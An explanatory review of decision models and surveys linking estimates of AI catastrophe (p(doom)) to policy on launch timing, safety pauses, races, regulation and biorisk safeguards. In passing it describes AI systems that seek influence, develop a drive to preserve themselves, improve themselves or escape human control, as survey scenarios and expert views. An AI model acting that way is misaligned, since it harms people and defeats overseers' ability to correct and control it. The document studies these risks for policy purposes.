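In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent system might find treatments for ageing and disease. The analysis covers only the interests of people alive now.

Bostrom first compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, an average person has about 40 years left. If a launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that everyone will face the death rate of a healthy young adult in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure p, launching increases life expectancy when

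(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97%. If success gives people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the cut-off falls to 33%. If those 60 years are also twice as good as life today, it rises to 67%. A minister with a p(doom) of 40% would need to know what success would bring before knowing whether to launch.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The equations lead to a simple rule. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before a launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the fraction of the remaining AI risk that safety research removes each year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

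(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ − ln(1 − r))

If the AI risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%. But each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying that year and missing the launch, which lowers their chance of benefiting by about two percentage points. The two effects are about equal, so waiting longer gains almost nothing.

The table shows Bostrom's waiting times, along with the level of risk at which the rule says to launch.

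| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk falls to | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 0.1% | 93% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | Now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
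| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* noticed that this is a misprint. The equations give 31.4 years.

With a 50% initial risk, it is best to launch immediately if safety research removes 1% of the risk a year, to wait 9.4 years if it removes 10%, and to wait less than a year if it removes 99%. Waiting gains little if progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. The initial risk determines how long it takes to reach the risk level at which launching is best, but that level depends only on the death rates and the speed of safety research.

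The launch level also differs from person to person, so people who agree on every probability can still want different launch dates. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch once the risk falls to about 48%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it falls to about 13%. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch.

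### Discounting, pauses and tests

The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching depends heavily on how much people value distant years. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years of present life, and the 40 years that people already have are worth about 18, so the cut-off drops from 97% to 44%. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the cut-off rises to about 72%.

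In another version, safety research speeds up once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch. It removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the following year, and then slows down. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, such a system is ten years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. He calculates that the best pause is 1.2 months if the risk today is 5% and 3.6 months if it is 20%. But it is 1.3 years at every value tested from 50% to 99%, because research has slowed by then and further waiting would do more harm than good. This is close to harsimony's claim that strategy doesn't depend on the risk estimate, but only in the upper half of the range.

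Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and pause before using it fully. The advice depends on safety research being much more productive at that late stage. If researchers could learn most of what they need from weaker systems, there would be less reason to hurry towards stronger ones.

Bostrom also adds safety tests. The decision-maker starts by thinking that a system's risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a very dangerous system fails often, but a pass does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Under the best policy, the decision-maker launches or keeps waiting depending on the results. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the risk at launch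 from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, testing brings the launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 because good results make further waiting unnecessary.

Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, testing improves the expected outcome by between 0.06% and 3.6%. Bostrom considers it unimportant that these gains are small, because the model's tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. Better tests would help more, but only if the people in charge were willing to change the launch date based on the results.

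### Objections to counting only people alive today

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects most strongly to Bostrom leaving out future generations. A failed launch would kill everyone alive and prevent anyone else from being born, but Bostrom's calculation counts only the deaths. Haggstrom worries that policymakers might take Bostrom's paper as a guide, even though it leaves the interests of future people for later work. Haggstrom holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first.

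One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how much this omission matters by supposing that people give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best selfish choice is to wait about 8 months, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,120 years. Giving up 10% of that leaves about 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. The same sacrifice delayed every launch in Bostrom's table by at least four years.

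A modest concern for the future removes every recommendation to launch immediately, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use Bostrom's table as policy advice. As long as safety research keeps making progress, even people who care only slightly about future generations should accept much less risk than Bostrom's figures suggest, though this doesn't show that long delays are right.

In reply to commenters, Bostrom says that a view limited to existing people may be one part of a sensible moral outlook, and that working out its implications separately is normal in philosophy. He also argues that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Another commenter accepts that governments don't give future people equal weight, but says this is very different from indifference to human extinction. The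 distinction matters because the calculation of a 10% sacrifice required only a little concern for the future.

Haggstrom also objects that the model counts years of good life instead of what people want. Many people would refuse to take a large risk of death for a thousand-year lifespan, and some wouldn't want to live that long. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but suggests it largely cancels out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. That argument doesn't apply to concern for people who haven't been born.

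Another objection builds on Bostrom's footnote saying that p(doom) could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. The first model's arithmetic would then make it acceptable to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answers that he never meant the model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below that. The later versions of the model partly address the objection by giving extra years less value in a life that is already long. He adds that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing a risky technology to go ahead.

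The average can also hide an unequal distribution of benefits. Suppose a successful launch gives a tenth of the population 1,400 years of life and leaves everyone else with 40. Average life expectancy rises to 176 years, which makes the highest acceptable risk 77%. For the nine tenths who gain nothing, the highest acceptable risk is zero. The model also omits launches that go badly without killing everyone, such as those that leave most people in permanent servitude.

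Several commenters asked why the alternatives to superintelligence were so limited. Medicine might extend life without it, and fewer people would then die during a delay. Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify a longer delay, and tests a case in which the death rate before launch falls to the level expected after a successful launch. If a system is five years away and the initial risk is 50%, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. But he doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, which a minister would need to know before using either number.

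At least in the basic model, people who repeat the calculation each year would not postpone the launch forever. Safety research lowers the risk while they wait, and the level of risk at which to launch stays fixed, so the remaining wait gets shorter. A commenter had worried that each new calculation would give the same number of years to wait, so they would never launch.

### Pacing when nobody knows how well safety research works

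Bostrom's waiting times depend on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what a regulator can guarantee without knowing that speed. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of losing control below a ceiling and prevent any stage of development from arriving more than a year late. A year is roughly how long a rival would need to catch up if the leading company stopped. The company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research.

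The figures come mostly from the AI Futures Project, which gave an example with a 75% chance of losing control if development ran at full speed for 18 months. Over those months, development would go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The final model's monthly risk would be 57 times the ceiling of about 1%, so safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. With all of the company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take at least 17.2 months in total.

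The two promises allow 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57, so the regulator can keep both the ceiling and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

Gan examines a strategy in which the company works only on safety at first and then follows the original development schedule. Because computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late can follow that schedule with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The strategy requires safety research to be more productive than the minimum needed to keep both promises, but by no more than 21%. At that productivity, the risk is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years.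 If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, customers lose the least, 4.1%, when the company starts with 7.5 months of safety work.

Slowing down doesn't automatically reduce the danger in Gan's model. Part of the risk comes from training each stronger AI system, and part from every month a system is in use. A company that takes longer to make the same advances but does no extra safety research adds months of exposure without making the advances safer. Gan therefore separates the length of a pause from what researchers do during it, a distinction that a single estimate of p(doom) doesn't capture.

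### When a rival can race

Gan treats the rival's progress as a deadline, but in the two-state model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the rival can also agree to pause. A state that races and wins has a fixed 15% chance of losing control. The paper varies the harm from losing control, relative to a benefit of 1 for winning safely. Its formulas also show what happens when the probability changes.

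Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser of a safe race gets no benefit, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. The paper's formulas then give two thresholds for the ratio of the harm from losing control to the benefit of winning safely. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. With twice as much uncertainty about the technology, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, since neither state can count on winning by cutting corners.

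A large lead can make the two states' interests diverge. If the leader has a 95% chance of winning when both follow the same policy, it does best by pausing even if its rival races. But the rival will race against a paused leader unless losing control is at least 3.9 times as bad as winning is good. A joint pause isn't stable in this situation, which the paper calls "subversion".

Someone who thinks extinction is hundreds of times worse than losing a race would conclude that both states should pause at a 15% risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that governments may be moving in that direction, citing opinion polls, researchers' warnings and the creation of government safety institutes. Two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it is safe. These are signs of growing concern,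 but they don't establish how leaders would weigh a catastrophe against a rival's victory. The model also has only one round, so neither state can respond if it later catches the other cheating.

### The minister's two advisers in each model

The risk estimates from the minister's advisers, 5% and 40%, can be used in all of these models. The table uses Jones's baseline assumptions for spending, Bostrom's basic version for the launch date, and Gan's assumed productivity for pacing. For the race, it assumes equally capable states. For pacing, it scales every source of danger so that the risk at full speed is 5% or 40%.

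| Decision | Adviser at 5% | Adviser at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Annual spending on safety | 33% of GDP | 53% of GDP |
| Build advanced AI, with logarithmic utility | Yes | No |
| Build advanced AI, with strong risk aversion | No | No |
| Launch date if research removes 1% of the risk a year | Now | Now |
| Launch date if research removes 10% of the risk a year | Now | In 7.3 years |
| Minimum safety work to meet the monthly ceiling | 3 months | 13 months |
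| Join a mutual pause if losing control is this many times as bad as winning is good | 2.9 | 0.2 |

An adviser couldn't use one p(doom) in every row, because the term refers to a different risk in each. For Jones, it is the risk of extinction over about ten years; for Bostrom, the risk that everyone dies at the launch; and for Gan, the risk of losing control during a period of rapid progress. In the race model, it is the risk taken by a state that races and wins.

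Both advisers' spending figures are too large to take literally, since no country could turn a third of its output into useful safety research. But both advisers want to spend far more than countries do now, so the minister can increase the budget without settling their disagreement. Whether to build AI depends more on values. If they are strongly risk-averse, both advisers would reject AI that only raised growth, but the adviser who puts the risk at 5% would accept it if it also halved mortality.

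Whether the advisers disagree about the launch date depends on how much safety research achieves while they wait. If research is slow, both launch now, but if it makes moderate progress, one waits seven years. Gan's model shows a similar interaction. If safety research is only a third as productive as assumed, the minimum time rises to about 10 months for the adviser at 5% and 39 months for the adviser at 40%, so the first might still keep to the 30-month limit but the second could not.

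In the race model, a higher probability makes a joint pause easier to sustain, but it can also make a state less willing to pause alone. At 5%, a state will pause alone if losing control is at least 5.2 times as bad as winning is good. At 40%, losing control must be at least 39 times as bad. The threshold rises because the model assumes that a state which takes more risk also gains more speed, so a state that pauses alone becomes more likely to lose. If the extra risk brought no extra speed, a higher probability would make pausing alone more attractive too.

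Models like these can show which facts and values a recommendation depends on, and when a plan's promises can't all be met, but the probabilities that go into them have to come from elsewhere. Gan's reduction from 75% to 8%, for example, bases both its starting estimate of the danger and the productivity of safety research on one group's judgments. Jones leaves out rivals, and Bostrom's basic model assumes that someone can choose the launch date. Bostrom warns that attempts to arrange a pause could push development into secret or military programmes, or turn a temporary pause into a permanent ban. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

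The speed at which safety work reduces the risk affects the best level of spending in Jones's model, the launch date in Bostrom's and the regulator's promises in Gan's. According to Gan, nobody has measured that speed. A minister who could pay for only one better estimate might learn more from an estimate of it than from another survey of p(doom), especially if both advisers already think the danger is large enough to justify more safety research.

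## Surveys on whether people with different estimates want different policies

Economists use models to work out which policy someone with a given estimate ought to prefer. A survey can show whether people with different estimates actually want different policies, but only if the same respondents give both their estimates and their policy preferences.

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked only about the risk. They sent a questionnaire to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had happened:

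- A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The survey called this "Superintelligence".
- Several AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
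- Developments in AI make a war between humans much worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

The median answers for these five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Individual answers varied far more than the medians, and for every scenario at least one person gave 70% or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds on a fair die).

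Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wanted to help researchers choose which scenarios to study and to help people with different views discuss them. "Superintelligence" had received much more scrutiny than the other scenarios, but respondents didn't consider it more likely, which is a good reason to study the others more. That choice doesn't require a p(doom), since the minister's advisers, who put the risk at 5% and 40%, could divide it among the scenarios in the same proportions.

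One reader complained that the results gave no guidance on what to do. The survey's definition of a catastrophe covered both reckless use of AI and a failure to use it well enough, which call for opposite measures. The organisers replied that they had never meant the survey to assess interventions.

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked respondents to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, and to say how they would feel about funders supporting each of 53 goals for reducing extreme risks. In October and November 2022, the think tank contacted 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 responded.

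Rethink Priorities shared a summary in an online folder, with a policy on how readers may pass it on, but no public analysis appears to show whether people with high estimates preferred different goals. With 107 people, a correlation would have to be about 0.19 or more to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If all 53 goals were tested, two or three would pass by chance even if the estimates made no difference.

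### Experts who disagree about the danger

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and said when they thought people should build AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Despite the paper's title, Field didn't ask respondents for a probability.

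The answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

Experts in the first cluster knew less about AI safety research. For example, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people, thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those familiar with the term. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but the links are weak. Familiarity with another safety concept had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. People who already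 worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers.

Of the experts surveyed, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

Respondents disagreed much more about how fast to develop AGI than about whether to take its dangers seriously. On a five-point scale, those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI 3.4 on average, while those who would never build it rated it 1.8. So beliefs about the danger were more closely related to the preferred speed of development than to whether respondents thought the danger was worth taking seriously. The survey had a response rate of about 10%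 and included only around ten safety researchers, so its percentages may not hold for the whole field.

A comparison between experts and voters produced a similar result. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about 18 risks. The voters thought the risks were more likely and more damaging, and were much more inclined to support slowing or pausing AI development. But more than half of each group wanted international bodies and agreements to manage the risks, rather than companies or national governments.

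This fits the idea that people who see more danger want slower progress, but doesn't establish it. The experts and voters differ in many other ways; for example, the experts' careers depend on AI research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also compared the two groups as a whole, so individual experts and voters could be exceptions to the pattern.

### Perceived risk and public support for regulation

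*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest links between perceived risk and policy support, using a survey of 1,099 US adults from mid-2023. Perceived risk was each person's average agreement with four statements, one that AI is likely to cause human extinction and three about harm to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations. Respondents also said whether they supported slowing AI development, and whether they supported bans on such things as AI smarter than humans and the data centres needed to train it.

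In July 2026, Lundgren and Tallberg published a much larger study in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, covering 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked people whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society and whether it requires regulation, and found a far weaker link between the two answers.

| Study | Policy | Correlation with perceived risk | Effect after adjusting for other factors |
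|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues | Slow AI development | 0.60 | 0.49 standard deviations more support for each standard deviation of perceived risk |
| Bullock and colleagues | Ban some advanced AI | 0.64 | 0.59 standard deviations more support for each standard deviation of perceived risk |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Regulate AI | 0.11 | 0.63 points more support among people who see AI as a risk than among those who see an opportunity |

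All of these answers used seven-point scales. In the American survey, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk (about 1.6 points) went with about 0.8 points more support for slowing down and 1 point more for bans. In the seven-country study, people who called AI a risk and people who called it an opportunity differed by 0.63 points, about as much as people with high and low levels of education.

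Support also did not rise steadily with perceived risk. People who considered AI neither a risk nor an opportunity supported regulation slightly less than those who considered it an opportunity, by 0.21 points. They may have had weaker opinions about AI.

Much of the gap between the studies could come from the policies they asked about. "Regulation" can mean privacy rules or safety tests, which appeal to people who expect AI to do a lot of good. In a European analysis, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), 72.9% of respondents who thought the current rules were too strict still supported legal requirements for AI. A ban on AI smarter than humans is much harder to support without believing such AI would be dangerous.

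The methods also differed. Bullock and colleagues averaged several questions, which reduces random error. Most of those questions asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and some people tend to agree with any statement, which can make unrelated answers look connected. Lundgren and Tallberg used single questions, and about 39% of their respondents failed a demanding attention check, so careless answers may have weakened the link they found.

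Comparisons between countries are another reason for caution. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI, but their average support for regulating it was also the highest of the seven countries, at 5.59 out of 7.

Lundgren and Tallberg also had people choose between pairs of proposed regulations. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was public safety rather than innovation. The effect was 22 points in the United Kingdom but 1 point in China, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Across the whole sample, people who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly. So perceived risk may be more closely related to what people want regulation to achieve than to whether they want any.

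Many people support strong measures without expecting a catastrophe. On average, respondents to the American survey slightly disagreed that AI is likely to cause extinction (3.86) but leaned towards supporting a ban on AI smarter than humans (4.66). Another US survey from 2023 estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it, although 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

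None of these public surveys can show whether people's preferred policy changes at some estimate between 5% and 40%. The minister's two advisers could both disagree that AI is "likely" to cause extinction, since both put the chance below one half, and the survey would then record the same answer for both.

### Polls on an unacceptable level of risk

A small poll on the effective altruism movement's forum asked directly for the lowest p(doom) at which developing AGI would be unacceptable, and the median answer was 1%. The median estimate of the chance that AGI would cause a mass loss of life was 15%. By those figures, the typical respondent put the risk far above the limit. But at most seven people answered the question about the limit and twelve answered the other, so the poll shows little even about the forum's readers.

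The answers also depend on what people count as doom. Of the 21 people asked about this who answered, about 80% didn't count a loss of human control as doom if people otherwise did well. One respondent who did count it would accept a p(doom) of up to 80%, reasoning that an AI in charge might still end poverty and disease. This respondent also wanted developers to pause after building AGI, to make the next step safer. Someone can therefore tolerate a very high p(doom) and still want a pause if they think it would reduce the risk.

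A commenter objected that the exact limit hardly matters, because any answer amounts to the number of people one is willing to kill in expectation, and a million expected deaths and a billion are both monstrous. The poll's organiser replied that even a 0.01% chance of extinction means roughly a million expected deaths. The organiser also asked about the billions of people AGI might save, and whether a vote at the United Nations would make the gamble acceptable.

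The commenter's rule leads to the same decision whether the risk is 1% or 50%, but it rests on a moral judgment that no expected benefit can justify imposing such a risk. The organiser instead weighs deaths against lives saved, so the decision depends on the size of the risk. Both of the minister's advisers give estimates above the poll's median limit of 1%, so both would refuse to build AGI if they adopted that limit, whereas Jones's limit of about 33% led them to different decisions.

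### Forecasting the effects of policies

Another way to connect probabilities to policy is to ask how much each policy would change them. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes a two-day workshop where Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried this with about 20 forecasters and subject experts. The participants discussed four possible versions of the world in 2030, identified what might lead to each, and made forecasts with and without particular policies in place.

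The participants were most hopeful about two measures. One would restrict access to models' application programming interfaces (APIs), which other software uses to send requests to a model, so that AI agents couldn't use them to improve themselves. The other, model export controls, would make it illegal to publish models above a certain level of ability.

| Policy | Chance of adoption | Forecast effect |
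|---|---|---|
| API restrictions | 7% by 2027 | Chance of self-improving AI agents falls from 90% to 67% |
| API restrictions and model export controls together | 5% by 2027 | The same chance falls from 90% to 60% |
| Limits on computing power | 15% by 2027 | Chance of more than ten leading developers in 2030 rises from 51% to 68% |
| Compulsory reports on large training runs | 15% by 2026 | Little change in the number of leading developers |
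| Chip software that tracks use | 7% by 2028 | Little change in the number of leading developers |

This is only a partial ranking, because the participants didn't estimate every policy's effect on the same outcome. For hardware measures, they forecast the number of leading developers. More developers could intensify the race, but the group that discussed limits on computing power thought the slower progress would probably matter more. For the two favoured measures, they forecast whether AI agents would improve the software that lets them act on their own, which isn't the same as a catastrophe. The participants gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, but Metaculus reports no estimate of how far either measure would lower it.

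The figures also suggest that API restrictions might do little by themselves. API restrictions have a 7% chance and both measures together have a 5% chance, so five sevenths of the cases with API restrictions also have export controls. The chance of self-improvement is 67% across all cases with API restrictions and 60% where both measures apply, so under API restrictions alone it would have to be about 84%, a fall of only 6 points from 90%. The medians come from just five or six people per question, so the numbers may be inconsistent by accident, but a minister who read only the first row of the table would expect a fall of 23 points.

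A policy might also appear effective because of when governments would adopt it. Participants put the chance of limits on computing power by 2025 at 10% without a moderate AI disaster and 30% with one. A world with such limits is therefore more likely to have suffered a disaster, which could also make people more careful in other ways. The forecasts can't separate the effect of that care from the effect of the policy.

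Metaculus doesn't report whether participants with higher estimates of the risk favoured different policies. But unlike the opinion surveys, the exercise gives the minister guesses at how much particular measures would achieve.

### Which belief comes first

If a survey found that people with a high p(doom) usually want a pause, their estimates might be the reason, but their policy views might also influence their estimates. Someone who wants a pause because they distrust AI companies or fear losing their job may give a high estimate partly to support that position.

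The published analyses differ in which variable they use to predict the other. Bullock and colleagues use perceived risk to predict support for restrictions, while *Understanding support for AI regulation* reports how fear varies with people's opinion of current regulation. Respondents who considered it too lax had a 59.8% chance of strongly fearing uncontrollable AI, compared with 28.7% for those who considered it appropriate. Surveys that measure fear and policy views at the same time can't establish which influences the other.

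A broader attitude, such as distrust of new technology, could also produce both opinions. Suppose half the population has this distrust, and in that half 80% of people give a high p(doom) and 80% want a pause. In the other half, both figures are 20%. Suppose also that within each half, people's estimates are unrelated to their views on a pause. Across the whole population, 68% of people with high estimates would want a pause, compared with 32% of those with low estimates. The correlation would be 0.36, even though changing a person's estimate would never change their mind about the pause.

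Field's clusters look like outlooks of this kind, because beliefs about control, danger and timing go together. Adjusting for other answers helps only if the survey measured the outlook. When Bullock and colleagues adjusted for trust in government, companies and AI, along with age, income and politics, the link between perceived risk and support for slowing down fell from 0.60 to 0.49. That rules out some simple explanations, but general attitudes to technology or risk could still account for part of the remaining link.

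People with similar estimates can also act very differently. Growiec and Prettner point out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI had all mentioned estimates of roughly 10% to 25% while their companies kept developing AI. Many people who want to halt AI would consider a 10% risk more than enough reason to do so.

A better test would change people's estimates and then see whether their policy views changed too. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages, three warning about the dangers of technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. The passages barely changed opinions, so the experiment couldn't show whether policy views change when estimates do.

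Kestin and Soares (2026) had more success in changing estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, they surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk and answered objections. Among the 89 people whose answers from before and after the event they could match, the average estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among people who had known little about the subject, but none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates.

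The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority had little room to grow, rising from 93% to 96%, though the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Soares was also arguing that the danger demands action, so the talk could have changed people's priorities without first changing their estimates. With no comparison group, Kestin and Soares can't rule out that some people gave the answers they thought the speaker wanted.

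Before the talk, 43% of the audience put the risk below 40%, but only 7% didn't agree that it should be a global priority. At least 36% must therefore have given an estimate below 40% and still agreed that the risk should be a priority. The audience was self-selected, and the survey didn't ask whether they wanted a halt.

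## Estimates used to choose safeguards and to release a model

Before a company releases a new AI model, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough and which protections it needs. To decide, they need an estimate of particular harms over a short period, with and without those protections. Researchers have produced such estimates for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

### Forecasting an epidemic with and without safeguards

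The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the likelihood of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Respondents then forecast again, assuming that AI had gained certain abilities and that companies and governments had responded.

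| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards would require developers to keep their most advanced models private, so that nobody could download and modify them, and to make the models harder to trick into giving dangerous help. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

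These answers fit the rule for adopting a safeguard because they show how much the risk would fall. The difference between the medians is 0.85 percentage points, so the safeguards would save at least 850 lives a year in expectation. At $10 million per life, the figure US agencies use, they are worth adopting if they cost less than about $8.5 billion a year. If the minister sees only a one in ten chance that AI will be this capable by 2028, and counts no benefit otherwise, the limit falls to $850 million a year. This difference is only a rough guide to how much a typical expert expects the safeguards to reduce the risk.

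You can't get that number from a p(doom), because an epidemic that killed 100,000 people wouldn't count as doom, and a single total doesn't show what would change if governments required DNA screening. The minister's advisers, whose p(doom) estimates are 5% and 40%, could agree with every row of the table and disagree only about how likely AI systems are to escape human control. They would then have the same reasons to support screening.

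Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that they should have raised their forecast for 2028 to about 1.5%.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

But a model that does well on a virology test might not help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed.

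Five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) and four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks. The trial found no sign that AI helped, but it was too small to rule out that AI doubles a novice's chance of success.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 77 forecasters had expected AI to be far more useful. Their median predictions were 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The virologists were furthest off, expecting 40% with AI, while the superforecasters expected 16%.

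Before and after learning the results, respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered both times, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them.

Respondents also said how the results of a repeat trial with newer models would affect their estimates of the outbreak risk. Their median estimate would be 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded with AI, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. These forecasts link a test result to the danger a model poses, which a minister couldn't judge from the result alone.

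People can disagree widely even about a narrow question. The middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, whereas the minister's advisers differ by a factor of eight. If everyone expected the safeguards to remove 68% of the risk, as the experts' medians imply, the most worth paying for them would range from about $34 million to about $6.8 billion a year. The range of estimates became much narrower after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, estimates of extinction risk did not narrow in this way after four months of debate.

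### Limits on computing power, capability and risk

Even with a good estimate, a company or regulator has to decide how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of limit for the most advanced models.

- A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.
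- A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon.
- A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a release might be allowed to raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by no more than one in a million.

Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm, so Koessler and colleagues would use it just to pick out models for closer inspection. Capabilities are a better guide, though the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether they can get access to it and how well society defends itself. A risk threshold takes all of this into account, but only if someone can estimate the risk.

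Other industries mostly use risk thresholds directly. A company estimates the risk of a planned activity and compares the estimate with the threshold. If the estimate is above it, the company adds safeguards and estimates the risk again.

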